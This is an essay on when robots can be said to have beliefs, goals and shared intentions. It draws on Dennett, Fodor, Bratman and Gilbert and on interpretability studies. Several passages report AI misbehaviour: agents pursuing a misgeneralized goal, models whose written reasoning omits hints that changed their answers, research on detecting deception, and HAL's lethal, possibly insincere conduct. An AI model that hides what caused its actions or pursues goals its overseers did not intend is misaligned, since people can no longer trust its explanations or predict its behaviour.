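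The distinction affects what a machine can do. An owner may say that her cleaning robot knows the stairs are dangerous. Many such robots have a sensor underneath that detects a sudden drop, and a rule that makes the wheels reverse when it does. That rule wouldn't help a robot place a cup safely on a table, whereas a belief that things fall when they go over an edge could help it both avoid the stairs and set the cup down well away from the table's edge.

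### Fodor's demand for an explicit state

Dennett told the story about the queen in a review of Jerry Fodor's 1975 book *The Language of Thought*, whose view of belief the story seems to contradict. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor held that a mature psychology will include states that are about things and also cause behaviour. For example, if John goes to the shop because he wants milk and believes the shop sells it, Fodor thought that something in John must both mean this and make him go. In his theory, the inner sentences do both, because thinking is computation on them.

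The chess program is awkward for this theory because it seems to act on the belief about its queen in every game, rather than merely having the potential to form it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the standard reply, which distinguishes rules from the data they operate on. Fodor allowed some rules to be implicit, as some must be in any computer, but he required the data to be explicit because a computation can only work on symbols that are there. A belief that is an actual step in someone's reasoning must therefore have explicit content. On this view, the program explicitly represents the board and the pieces, and its tendency to bring its queen out early is a by-product of its rules.

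An explicit symbol is not enough for a belief either. When a computer multiplies two numbers, it manipulates many ones and zeros that don't match any thought people would attribute to it. Fodor's defenders answer that the whole system has to stand in the right relation to a symbol, and that the small steps of a calculation involve only parts of the system.

Fodor's main evidence was the success of everyday psychology. For example, a stranger telephones from Arizona and invites Fodor to lecture on Tuesday, Fodor names his flight, and days later they meet at the airport. In *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), Dennett replied that he had long praised this predictive power himself, but that Fodor had not shown why it requires beliefs to be distinct causes inside the head. He still thought it sensible to try Fodor's simple theory first, since biologists had learned a great deal by treating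 genes as simple units written in DNA, even if the molecular details turned out not to fit that picture very well.

Dennett and Fodor also disagreed about concepts. A small child recognizes his father and uses the word "father", but shows no sign of understanding "male" or "parent". Dennett would say that the child gradually approaches the adult concept as he learns more. Fodor would say that there is a definite fact about which concept the child has, though perhaps nobody can discover it. The same question arises for a robot that can find and carry cups but has no information about drinking, heat or breakage. Dennett's answer suits the robot better, because its owner can find out how much information it has about cups, and it is hard to see what further fact she could be missing.

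Cummins and Fodor have the stronger case if saying that the chess program "believes" something about its queen is meant to explain its play, while Dennett's usage is harmless if the purpose is to beat the program. But even a player who only wants to win has a reason to care about the mechanism. If the program brings its queen out early because of how good opponents exploit its weak tactics, a beginner will probably not see it happen. If the programmer wrote an instruction to do so, a beginner will see it too. If the program has an explicit belief that it can revise, it may stop after losing its queen ten times. The description "it thinks it should get its queen out early" fits all three programs equally well until the opponent changes.

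### Three robots that go to a lamp

Suppose a woman owns three small robots. When she switches on a lamp, each robot turns and rolls across the room towards it. She says that all three want to be near the lamp.

One of them is a light-seeker of a kind that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. It has two light sensors at the front, a motor for each wheel and two crossed wires, so that the left sensor drives the right wheel and the right sensor drives the left wheel. If the sensors receive amounts of light s_L and s_R, the wheel speeds are

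v_R = k · s_L and v_L = k · s_R,

where k is a constant. With the wheels a distance d apart, the robot turns left at a rate of

(v_R − v_L) / d = k (s_L − s_R) / d.

When the lamp is to the robot's left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the robot turns left. Once the lamp is straight ahead, both wheels turn at the same speed and the robot goes straight. Nothing in the robot represents the lamp or being near it.

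Another robot is a planner. It has a map of the room and a record in memory that its target is the lamp, which is four metres along one wall and two metres out. Its program searches the map for the most efficient route to that position and follows it. An engineer could read the record, or change it so that the robot goes to the door instead. The record explicitly represents a goal and has the kind of causal role Fodor wanted.

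The remaining robot uses a neural network that turns camera images into wheel speeds. Its engineers ran it through many thousands of simulated evenings, rewarded it for reaching the lamp, and had a program adjust the numbers in the network to make the rewarded movements more likely. They did not write a goal into it. The network may have developed something like the planner's record or the crossed wires, and its engineers cannot tell which by reading the numbers.

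On an ordinary evening the three robots may take nearly the same path. They differ when the owner changes something.

| Change | Light-seeker | Planner | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp goes out halfway | It stops, because no light reaches its sensors | It carries on to the recorded position | It carries on only if it learned to keep track of where the lamp was |
| Someone puts a low box in the way | It drives into the box | It plans a way round, provided its sensors detect the box | It goes round if training prepared it for obstacles like this |
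| Someone opens the curtains on a sunny morning | It heads for the window | It goes to the lamp | It may go to the window, if heading for the brightest thing in view was good enough in training |

The owner's description, "wants to be near the lamp," is most accurate for the planner. Even there it may suggest too much, because the planner's record doesn't imply that the robot enjoys the lamp or would miss it. For the light-seeker, the description summarizes how it moves in a dark room with one light. For the trained network, both the owner and the makers have to find out how much the description covers.

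### Finding out what a trained network is after

An experiment with a video game shows how easily an agent's makers can be wrong about what it has learned to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps from the left of a level past obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end. The agents became good at the game, and anyone watching would have said they wanted the coin. When the researchers put the coin in other places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They missed it less often if it had been somewhere else in a small share of the training levels.

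Bayes' rule shows why success in training could not reveal this. An agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach the end behave identically when the coin is at the end, so each new level is equally probable under both hypotheses. Suppose an observer starts out 90 per cent sure that the agent wants the coin, since that is what it earns rewards for. After a thousand perfect levels she should still be 90 per cent sure. Now she moves the coin, and the agent runs past it. Suppose an agent that wanted the coin would do this only 5 per cent of the time, and one that wanted to reach the end would do it 80 per cent of the time. The probability that it wants the coin is then

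(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.36,

and a second level with the same result brings it down to about 0.03.

This experiment examined only behaviour. It is strong evidence that the agents had not learned to pursue the coin wherever it was, but weaker evidence that their goal was to reach the end. The end was always to the right, so a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would produce much the same behaviour. Looking inside the network helps to distinguish such a habit from a goal.

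Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Thinking ahead helps because the player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure or model of the rules.

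The researchers looked for plans with linear probes. A probe takes the list of activation values that the network has for one square of the board, call it h, and calculates a score for each possible answer to a question. One of their questions was in which direction, if any, a box will next leave this square. For each direction i, the score is

score_i = w_i · h + b_i,

where the researchers fit the weights w_i and the constant b_i to games whose outcome they already know. The probe's answer is the direction with the highest score. Probes that used the network's activations predicted future moves much better than probes that used only the visible board, so the activations contained information about what the player was going to do many moves later.

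The researchers then tested whether the network used this information or merely contained it. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added the weights w_i for the long route to the activations on the relevant squares to try to change the network's plan. The player then usually took the long route. The plans also became more accurate when the player stood still for a few steps at the start, and the network seemed to extend them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares at the same time.

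These plans are internal representations in the full sense, because they carry information about the future and the network uses them to choose its moves. Someone who says that this player is planning to push the left-hand box first may therefore be right about what is inside it, and not just about its moves. The plans are means to an end, however, and the researchers did not find a separate representation of the end itself, the wish to have every box on a marked square. That wish may be present only in the way the network builds and selects its plans.

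A goal that exists only in this way would be what Dennett called a tacit representation. A Google DeepMind interpretability researcher applied the idea to neural networks in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. A chess player probably has some mental representation of the board, but working out a move on the mental board is much the same problem as working it out on the real one. At some point the player must be able to do something, such as move a knight correctly, without consulting a further representation of the rule. A network might likewise handle knights correctly through many small circuits, none of which represents the rule.

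The post also warns against expecting too much from an explicit item when researchers find one. If part of a network becomes active whenever the text is in Arabic, researchers know where the network registers the language, but not how it recognizes it. That part might respond only to the alphabet, or to grammar too.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give another example from chess. A program that searches through possible moves may often play a discovered attack, in which one piece moves aside so that a piece behind it attacks an enemy piece. An opponent could rely on this pattern, yet the search might arrive at each of these moves separately, with no common cause that a probe could find. Smith and colleagues do not think language models work quite like this. The example shows only that a regular pattern in behaviour need not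 have a single mechanism behind it, so failing to find an inner goal does not prove that attributing one is useless.

### Models that drive robots

Engineers now control real robots with vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States and Integration into a Cognitive Architecture*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied probes to one such model, OpenVLA, during simulated pick-and-place tasks. From the activations in most layers, they could decode how the objects were arranged and what the robot was doing with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Contrary to their expectation, information about objects did not appear in earlier layers than information about actions.

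If an owner says such a robot "knows" the bowl is on the plate, the network does carry that information. But the probes don't show that the robot uses this information, because the researchers read the activations without changing them.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found directions in the activations of two models that corresponded to ideas such as speed and direction of movement. When they strengthened these directions, the robots' movements changed accordingly, both in simulation and on a real robotic arm. This is better evidence that the models use these representations than detecting them alone would be. But the representations concern how a robot moves, and a robot could have a usable representation of "fast" or "up" without representing its goal. Neither study produced evidence of anything as definite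 as the plans in the Sokoban network, let alone a recorded goal like the planner's.

Smith and colleagues explain why it is hard in practice to work out what a language model wants. We can usually guess an animal's desires, since most of what it does concerns feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating, and its actions then reveal what it believes. With a language model we are unsure of both its beliefs and its desires, so its behaviour fits many combinations of the two. Assuming that a robot wants to do what its owner asked can make it easier to interpret, but only if the instruction actually guides its movements.

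### What a robot can perceive

The owner can also be wrong about a robot's beliefs, for simpler reasons. Thellman and Ziemke argued in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* (2021) that people often cannot judge what a robot knows about the objects and events around it, because they do not understand how it perceives them. They thought this problem was especially hard for social robots. People who share a room with a robot have to refer to things in the room and react to events together with the robot, which is difficult if they are wrong about what it has noticed.

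A robot's appearance can make this worse. The small humanoid NAO has two round eyes, but these are lights, and its cameras are in its forehead and near its mouth. This makes little difference to where it seems to be looking, but the mismatch is larger in other robots. Some navigate with a laser that scans the room at ankle height. Such a robot can detect the legs of a table in complete darkness but may not detect the table top. An owner who assumes the robot sees what she sees will credit it with too little knowledge at night and too much during the day.

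Detecting an object is also different from recognizing it. A robot may register a cup as an obstacle and steer round it without classifying it as the cup its owner asked for. To her, it looks as though the robot saw the cup and ignored her. Thellman and Ziemke recommended that researchers find out when and why people form such mistaken ideas, and that designers create interactions that show people what information the robot has. For instance, a robot that says "I can't find a cup" gives its owner a chance to correct her mistake.

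Even a correct attribution of belief is often more precise than anything in the robot. Smith and colleagues consider a man who says he left his keycard at home. There may be no exact answer to whether he believes he left it in the bedroom, on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, the household robot's owner says that it believes her tea is on the table, but its memory may contain only the label "cup", a set of coordinates and a confidence score for the classification. This record can meet Cummins's conditions for belief, since the robot uses it in planning and updates it when the camera sends new images. But it is a belief about a cup at a certain place, and the owner has added that the cup holds tea and that the tea is hers.

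Some attributions include beliefs about other minds. Suppose a robot lowers its head and makes a sad sound when its battery is low, and its owner thinks it wants her to feel sorry for it. Smith and colleagues discuss a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. The owner can test this by seeing whether the dog changes its approach when she is clearly sceptical. The robot's owner could test her robot by leaving the room. If it makes the same sound with nobody there to hear it, it probably isn't trying to affect her feelings.

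### The reasons a robot gives

When a talking robot explains what it did, its owner may treat the explanation as a report of what went on inside it. Whether she should depends on how the robot produced the explanation. Designers can program a robot's planner to build each sentence from the goal and route in its memory. If the robot then says it went round by the window because its map showed a box in the hallway, the same record produced both the route and the sentence, and the explanation is as reliable as the link between them. If a language model composes the explanation separately, it may produce what a person would plausibly say in the circumstances, whether or not that was why the robot acted.

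Most evidence on this comes from language models without bodies. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave a model a hint about the right answer to a test question, sometimes by hiding it in the data that accompanied the question. The hint often made the model switch to that answer, but the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. Someone who read the reasoning would usually have missed part of what caused the answer.

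Some researchers have taken such omissions as signs of deception. Summerfield and colleagues urge more caution and compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. People who lived with the animals interpreted their signs generously and wrote down the most impressive ones. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything that a chimpanzee called Nim signed, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. A model may fail to mention a hint without intending to hide it, because its written reasoning may be an incomplete record of what it computed.

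Written reasoning can help cause a robot's behaviour, though. According to Smith and colleagues, the models of 2025 had to write out long chains of reasoning to carry out complicated plans. If a robot can do a ten-step errand only by first working it out in writing, then the text is part of what causes its behaviour. An explanation that the robot gives afterwards, in answer to a question, plays no part in causing the behaviour it explains.

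A robot's owner, unlike someone who only exchanges text with a machine, can compare what it says with what it does, as with the announcement about the blue cup. Smith and colleagues point out that a purely conversational model offers no clear difference between the two, so when it contradicts itself, it is hard to decide which statement to believe. Suppose the robot says it goes round the rug to avoid spilling its owner's tea. She can send it across the room without any tea. If it still goes round the rug, the tea was not the reason, or at least not the whole reason. Perhaps its map marks the rug as an obstacle.

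### When the difference matters

Much of the time, an owner can predict what her robot will do without knowing whether it has a stored goal, a learned plan or a set of habits. If it brings the cup whenever she asks and nothing in the house changes, her predictions will be the same in each case. The distinction matters when things that have always occurred together no longer do, as when the coin is moved away from the end of the level.

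Summerfield and colleagues recall Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof. His trainer unknowingly let out a breath when Hans had stamped the right number of times, and Hans took this as a signal to stop. Someone who believed Hans could add could predict his behavior very well as long as the trainer was present and knew the answer.

Something similar can happen with models that control robots. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested several of them on altered versions of a popular set of simulated household tasks. The models succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the standard tasks, but when the researchers changed the objects, their positions, the instructions or the surroundings, success fell to zero in some conditions. Some models kept making the same grasping movements after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object,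 and their behaviour hardly changed when the instruction was gibberish. Someone who had watched only the standard tasks would have said that the robot understood the request and wanted to carry it out. She would have been wrong about why the robot moved as it did, even though she would have predicted nearly every movement correctly.

Newer models may do better on these tests, and a robot with more varied training will usually surprise its owner less often. But a long record of success in one living room is weak evidence of what the robot will do in another room, after a software update, or when a child has put a toy where the cup usually is. The owner can learn more from a few deliberate changes than from another month of the usual routine. For example, she can move the cup when the robot can't see her do it, or ask for something that isn't there.

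## What it takes to be a social partner

An owner may know from a few tests that her robot has a stored goal of bringing her the cup and a record of where the cup is, but still wonder whether it is a social partner. Suppose that after dinner she carries the plates to the dishwasher and the robot carries the cups. If she says that they are clearing the table together, she might mean only that the robot reacts when she speaks or points. She might also mean that each adjusts to what the other does, that both intend to clear the table together, that they have made a commitment to each other, or that each must answer to the other for what goes wrong. A robot can meet the easier conditions without meeting the harder ones.

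### Cues and coordination

A robot responds to social cues if, for example, it turns its camera towards whoever is speaking or opens its gripper when someone holds out a cup. To do this it needs only a way to detect the cue and a suitable reaction to it, both of which an automatic door has.

People also behave socially towards things that do not respond. In *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) discuss a driver who begs and scolds a car that won't start. They say this is not a social interaction, whatever the driver feels, because the car does not respond.

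Coordination requires each side to adjust to the other. If the owner and the robot meet in the hallway, she may step to the left while the robot replans its route to the right. Strangers on a crowded pavement adjust in the same way, and the philosopher Margaret Gilbert used them to show that walking together involves much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts an example John Searle used to make the same point. When it starts to rain in a park, people run to the same shelter. Dancers might make exactly the same movements as part of a performance, but only the dancers are doing something together. Likewise, a film of the owner and the robot in the kitchen would not show whether they were clearing the table together or just keeping out of each other's way.

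Clark and Fischer expect more than this of a social agent. They think it must take part in joint activities, communicate well enough to move them along, build up shared knowledge with each individual, and check that the two sides have understood each other. A robot concierge they describe did a little of this when a woman told it she needed to powder her nose. It asked her to rephrase the question, then told her where the bathroom was. In the kitchen, if the owner says "the other one", the robot has to remember which cups they were talking about. It should also not assume that a guest who has just walked in knows this.

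### Sharing an intention

What the strangers on the pavement lack, according to the American philosopher Michael Bratman, is a shared intention. He explains shared intentions by the way individuals plan. Someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month can leave open how she will get there from the airport, but the plan already rules out a ticket to Paris and obliges her to buy one to Boston at some point. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, argues that two people can share an intention by having individual plans of this kind that connect in the right way. If they share an intention to travel to Boston together, then typically:

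1. Each intends that they travel to Boston together. Here "together" can mean as little as being on the same plane, since otherwise the definition would assume what it is meant to explain.
2. Each intends the trip to come about partly through the other's intention. This excludes getting a companion to Boston by locking him in the boot of the car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
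4. Each will normally keep the intention if, but only if, the other does.
5. All of this is more or less out in the open.

Two people who both intend to paint their house don't meet the requirement that plans fit together if one intends to paint it green all over and the other purple all over. They can have different reasons for painting it.

Bratman argues that I can intend what *we* will do, such as travel together, even though I don't control what you do. If I know you will carry on as long as I do, my own decision settles whether we go. He also explains why partners help each other. If I intend that we travel together and you can't manage your luggage, then getting you onto the plane is part of what I intend, and I would be irrational not to help.

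The household robot may have the stored goal that the table be clear without having the goal that it and its owner clear it together. A robot with only the first goal treats its owner as a moving object that sometimes reduces the amount of work. If it could finish sooner by shutting her out of the kitchen, its goal would give it no reason not to. An engineer could give it a different goal that includes her part in the job. The robot would then have a reason to hold the dishwasher open when her hands were full, and to stop when she had plainly given up for the evening. She could test whether it had this goal by sitting down with a book halfway through and seeing whether it stopped.

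Bratman allows that much of what partners intend may be implicit in how they are disposed to respond, so the robot would not need a stored sentence for each condition. He also claims only that his conditions are sufficient, so a robot that fails one of them might still act together with its owner in some other way. But he assumes that a planner who knowingly acts against a shared plan is open to criticism as irrational. If the robot fetches a cup and then puts it back on the table, its owner will more naturally complain to the manufacturer than criticize the robot as irrational.

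### Commitments and complaints

Gilbert thinks that people who act together also owe each other something. In her account, they form a joint commitment by each openly expressing readiness to be committed with the other. An exchange as short as "Want to?" and "Sure" can be enough, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality*, and either party may then rebuke the other for not doing their part or for taking an unfair share of the proceeds. Neither may end or change the commitment without the other's agreement. As Bratman (2008) explains her view, these obligations are not essentially moral.

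Bratman doubts that shared intentions always create obligations. They may not when two people walk together for only a moment, when one has tricked or forced the other into taking part, or when the two are torturing somebody. He also imagines musicians who have been reading Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, and who insist that they owe one another nothing. They could still play a string quartet superbly. The cellist would keep in time with the viola because she intends that they play the piece together. Gilbert's rule about leaving also seems too strict for a casual walk, which most people would think they can end without asking permission. But she is right about many ordinary arrangements, including most of those in which one person relies on another.

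Suppose the owner asks the robot whether it wants to clear the table and it says "Sure". A programmer can make it say this, record the agreement, put the job ahead of recharging and ask to be excused if its battery runs low. These features would make the robot more reliable and give the owner better grounds for leaving the cups to it, but they do not establish that it owes her anything. If she wanders off and the robot says, "You said you would help," she may feel a little guilty, but she will probably not think she has let it down as she would have let down a friend. On Gilbert's account, both sides of a joint commitment have the right to complain, so an arrangement in which only one side has that right is not a joint commitment.

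### Resentment and repair

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson described what he called the participant attitude. We take it towards people when we are grateful to them, resent what they do or forgive them. We can instead take an objective attitude, and think of someone as a case to manage, treat or train. (Dennett thought that Strawson and the neuroscientist Donald MacKay had failed to separate the participant attitude from the intentional stance.)

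Strawson noticed that excuses work in two ways. If a man steps on your hand and you learn that he didn't see it, you stop resenting what he did, but you still regard him as someone you could resent. If you learn that he is suffering from a delusion, you may temporarily stop regarding him that way.

Suppose the robot rolls over its owner's foot. She may shout at it, but she will then ask whether the sensor is dirty and whether it will happen again. She takes the objective attitude from the start, even if she explains the accident entirely by what the robot believed and wanted. "It didn't see you" does not work as an excuse, because she had no settled resentment for it to remove. For the participant attitude to make sense, the robot would have to be able to understand her complaint as a complaint, and not just as a signal to steer further left.

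### Dennett's six conditions

Dennett asked what a thing must be like before we can hold it responsible in this way. A person in the moral sense is accountable and has both rights and responsibilities. Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), took six familiar ideas about persons, each of which he thought identified a necessary condition:

1. Persons are rational.
2. We ascribe states such as beliefs and desires to them.
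3. Whether something is a person depends partly on the attitude that others take towards it.
4. A person must be able to return that attitude.
5. A person must be able to communicate in words.
6. A person is conscious in some special way, perhaps by being self-conscious.

Dennett argued that the order of these conditions matters. Rationality, beliefs and the attitude of others go together, and they make something an intentional system. Chess computers qualify, and so, barely, does a potted ivy that grows round a corner because it "wants" the light. Something must be an intentional system to return the attitude, must be able to return it to really communicate, and must communicate to have the kind of self-consciousness that responsibility requires.

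To return the attitude, a thing must treat others as having beliefs and desires. Dennett called something a second-order intentional system if we ascribe to it beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, whether its own or another's. A dog that wants its supper has a first-order desire, but if it wants its master to believe it is hungry, that desire is second-order because it is about a belief.

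It is easy to credit an animal with too much mind, so Dennett recommended the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's principle of crediting it with no more than its behaviour requires. A dog that begs may believe only that begging produces supper, not that begging makes its master believe it wants supper. People similarly put coins in a vending machine without supposing that the coins make the machine believe they want chocolate.

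### The dog that wanted the chair

A correspondent, Peter Ashley, sent Dennett what looked like a better case. Ashley was sitting in the only chair where his dog was allowed to sleep. The dog whimpered in front of him to no effect, then went to the front door and scratched at it. He got up to let her out, and she ran back and climbed into the chair.

The dog seems to have wanted Ashley to believe that she wanted to go out. That is a third-order state, a desire about a belief about a desire. The deception makes the case stronger because Ashley's belief about what she wanted was false, so only that belief can explain why he walked to the door. If the dog planned on his mistake, she must have had some grasp of what he would believe.

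Dennett then saw a simpler explanation, of the same kind as for the dog that whines to be let into the garden. Ashley had probably got up many times before when his dog scratched at the door, so she only needed to have learned that scratching makes him go there. This explanation would have failed if she had done something new, such as running to the window and growling at nothing, but Dennett found such cleverness in a dog highly implausible.

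A robot may be in the same position as the dog. Suppose it is heading to the kitchen and its owner is standing in the doorway. It says, "Excuse me, could you step aside?" and she does. We could say that the robot wants her to know that it wants to get past, or that it has the goal of reaching the kitchen and a rule that saying this sentence clears doorways. By Lloyd Morgan's principle, we should prefer the second explanation. If the robot says the same thing to a coat stand, we can conclude that it is following the rule.

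Testing whether the robot has more than the rule requires a case in which the owner acts on a false belief. Suppose she thinks it is heading for the pantry, so she moves out of the way of the pantry and blocks the kitchen completely. A robot that has only the rule will ask her again, while one that keeps track of her beliefs will tell her that it is going to the kitchen. Now suppose she knows where it is going but has moved to the same spot to avoid broken glass. Telling her about the kitchen would then be pointless. If the robot corrects her only when she is mistaken, and does so in situations nobody has specifically prepared it for, the simple rule no longer explains its behaviour.

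Engineers could add a rule for the pantry and another for the glass, and a trained network could learn many such responses separately. The robot's success would mean more if it extended to different tasks. For example, it might tell its owner that a guest has moved her tea, but only if she was out of the room, and keep quiet about a birthday present she has not yet seen. Researchers could also look inside the robot for a record of where she *thinks* the cup is, separate from the record of where it is. They could then alter the record of her belief and see whether the robot treats her differently, as other researchers did with the plans of the network that plays Sokoban.

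A robot that talks by means of a language model needs particularly careful tests. In a standard psychological test, one character moves an object from one box to another while a second character is away, and the subject must predict where the second will look for it. This story may appear so often in the model's training text that a correct answer shows very little. Changing a detail that reverses the answer is more informative, such as making the boxes transparent or having somebody telephone the absent character with the news. Even a correct answer to the changed version does not show that the program steering the robot uses that answer.

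Dennett's own definition is less demanding than these tests. Some birds that nest near the ground pretend to have a broken wing, which draws predators such as foxes away from the nest. The fox has usually not seen the trick before, so the bird cannot have trained it to respond. Yet the behaviour is rigid and instinctive, and nobody supposes that the bird reasons about foxes. Dennett still counted the bird as a second-order intentional system, because the trick works by giving the fox a false belief, and one can explain it that way even if no one, including evolution, ever thought of deceiving the fox.

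By that standard, a robot with a fixed "Excuse me" might already qualify, since the phrase works by letting people know where the robot wants to go, and its designers chose it for that reason. Dennett acknowledged a vast difference between instinct and more versatile behaviour, and that difference is what matters for partnership. The bird's trick is useful only for leading predators astray, whereas a partner has to deal with whatever the other person misunderstands.

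### Speaking and answering for oneself

According to the British philosopher Paul Grice, communicating in words requires more than second-order states. When someone means something by a remark, she intends her hearer to respond in some way, to recognize that she intends this, and to respond partly because he recognizes it. Dennett gives an example in which not all of these intentions are present. He leaves out the china his daughter has broken so that his wife will find it. He wants his wife to believe something, but his plan works equally well if she never suspects that he had one, so he has not told her anything.

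In 1976 Dennett thought that people did not communicate with computers in this sense. A programmer who typed instructions in Fortran, an early programming language, did not need the machine to recognize her intentions. The contrast with human communication is less sharp now that people speak to robots in ordinary sentences. If a robot's owner says, "It's cold in here," and the robot shuts the window, her remark works because the robot's program inferred what she wanted. It is harder to say whether the robot means anything when it speaks to her. When it says "Excuse me," the words work because she recognizes what they are for, but perhaps nothing in the robot depends on her recognizing this.

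Dennett based the last step, from communication to self-consciousness, partly on Elizabeth Anscombe's view that a person can be responsible for an action only if she was aware of doing it under the relevant description. He explained this by the practice of asking for reasons. We ask people why they did something because they are in a special position to tell us, and because we may be able to talk them out of doing it again. Someone who can't listen to reason on some matter can't be responsible for it.

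Harry Frankfurt added that persons care about which of their desires they act on. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that desire. Frankfurt called a creature without any such second-order wishes a "wanton", and thought that all animals other than humans were wantons. Dennett suggested that a person tries to change her own desires the way she would try to change somebody else's, by arguing, bribing or threatening. The tea-fetching robot is a wanton because, although it may rank its goals and drop one for another, it does not object to having any of them.

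Dennett thought that even a robot that met all six conditions would not automatically be a person, because the conditions describe an ideal that no human being fully meets either. Any threshold for meeting them well enough would be arbitrary. We also lose confidence that someone is a person when we most need it, after serious wrongdoing, because the wrongdoing is itself some evidence that the wrongdoer was not thinking rationally.

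Young, in *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood*, objects that second-order states are not necessary. He imagines Jones, who is paralysed, deaf, blind and badly brain-damaged after an accident. Jones wants to eat and to live, but never thinks about his own wants or anyone else's. Young also imagines Grundy, an intelligent creature who kills people because he takes them for hostile machines. Grundy has no beliefs about anyone's beliefs, but Young thinks we would still hold him accountable for the killings.

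The case of Jones is convincing about rights. We would not think we could do as we liked with him, so a being can have claims on us without being answerable to us. Dennett's single notion of a moral person covers both having claims and being answerable, but what an owner owes her robot may differ from what it owes her. The case of Grundy is less convincing. We would certainly stop him, but blaming him assumes that he could understand what he had done to his victims, and by Young's own description he could not. Young also mentions that the law makes corporations liable for harm whether or not they have intentions. A court could likewise hold a robot liable without anyone thinking it deserved blame.

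### Deep Blue and HAL

Twenty years later, Dennett (1996) applied the argument to HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and kills most of the crew. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* compares HAL with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that had just beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of a match. Dennett gave Deep Blue the credit for that game because its chief designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, had not found the winning moves and would not have dared to play some of them. We may congratulate Hsu, but only as we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers when Kasparov wins.

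Deserving credit for a chess game requires much less than moral responsibility does. A grandmaster might deliberately lose a game to save someone's life, and we might blame him if he refused. Nobody could blame Deep Blue, because it has information only about chess and cannot even consider cheating. Dennett thought that to act in the wider world, it would need to monitor its own thinking, notice bad habits and criticize its own policies. It would have to become a higher-order intentional system, which he called a necessary condition of moral responsibility. HAL seems to be one, since he remarks that he can't get rid of a suspicion and assures the crew of his enthusiasm for the mission. Dennett pointed out that a being that can give such an assurance sincerely must also be able to give it insincerely.

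HAL might still be excused if he was insane or if his training amounted to brainwashing. Dennett's test for brainwashing is whether the agent can still think for himself, which requires that new evidence and arguments can change his mind.

An owner can try a modest version of this test at home. Suppose she tells her robot to keep the stair gate shut because a toddler is coming to stay. A robot that only follows instructions will keep the gate shut, but one that responds to the reason will also stop leaving hot tea on the low table, and may open the gate again once the child has gone home. Passing would not make the robot a moral agent, since it might care about the toddler only because its owner does. But if it can't do even this, giving it reasons achieves no more than giving it orders.

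### What people are doing when they play along

The household robot coordinates well, may come close to sharing an intention, and is not answerable for anything. Yet people greet, thank and apologize to such robots. Researchers disagree about what these people are doing.

The philosopher Raul Hakli denies that robots are autonomous agents in the sense that matters for responsibility. Social interaction typically involves commitments and similar ties, so he argues that robots are, strictly speaking, incapable of it. But engineers can make robots behave as if they were cooperating, and people can work with them more easily by ascribing social abilities to them. Hakli regards this as a social stance, which people take for practical purposes and which goes further than the intentional stance. On his view, the owner who says "thank you" need not be making a mistake, as long as she doesn't think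 the robot has earned her thanks.

Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, think that someone who interacts with a social robot is taking part in a pretence. They compare social robots with puppets and ventriloquists' dummies, and distinguish three ways of looking at one. Asimo, a humanoid robot made by Honda, can be seen as a machine of metal and plastic, as a prop whose shape and movements depict somebody, or as the character it depicts, a small person who likes to kick footballs. Someone who plays football with Asimo imagines that she is playing with the character, but she does not forget the machine, and the ball and the kick are real.

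Clark and Fischer's main example is a conversation between a robot called Smooth and three Danish adults, one of whom they call Beth. When Smooth offered a toast in English, Beth lifted her glass and said "Cheers", although the robot had no arms and could not drink. A moment later she turned to her friend and talked to him in Danish in front of Smooth, which would have been rude if Smooth had been a person. Her two companions never spoke to the robot. Clark and Fischer explain that Beth was willing to play along and the others were not, and that she could drop the pretence whenever she liked.

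Other studies also found that only some people play along. When a robot called Robovie greeted children and teenagers in a laboratory and offered to shake hands, 97 per cent responded in kind. In the lobby of a Danish concert hall, 78 per cent returned Smooth's greeting, and in another laboratory only 40 per cent returned a robotic wheelchair's greeting. Of the young people who met Robovie, 60 per cent said it had feelings, but 89 per cent said a person could sell it. These answers seem inconsistent unless "Robovie" means the character in one question and the machine in the other.

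In *Social Robots and the Intentional Stance*, Veit and Browning suggest that Dennett's stances explain the same facts. Beth took the intentional stance when she returned the toast and the design stance when she ignored the robot. People differ in personality, experience and purpose, so some take the intentional stance more readily than others. Anyone can also switch between stances without contradiction, as with the chess computer. Veit and Browning regard this as an addition to the theory of depictions, not a rival to it.

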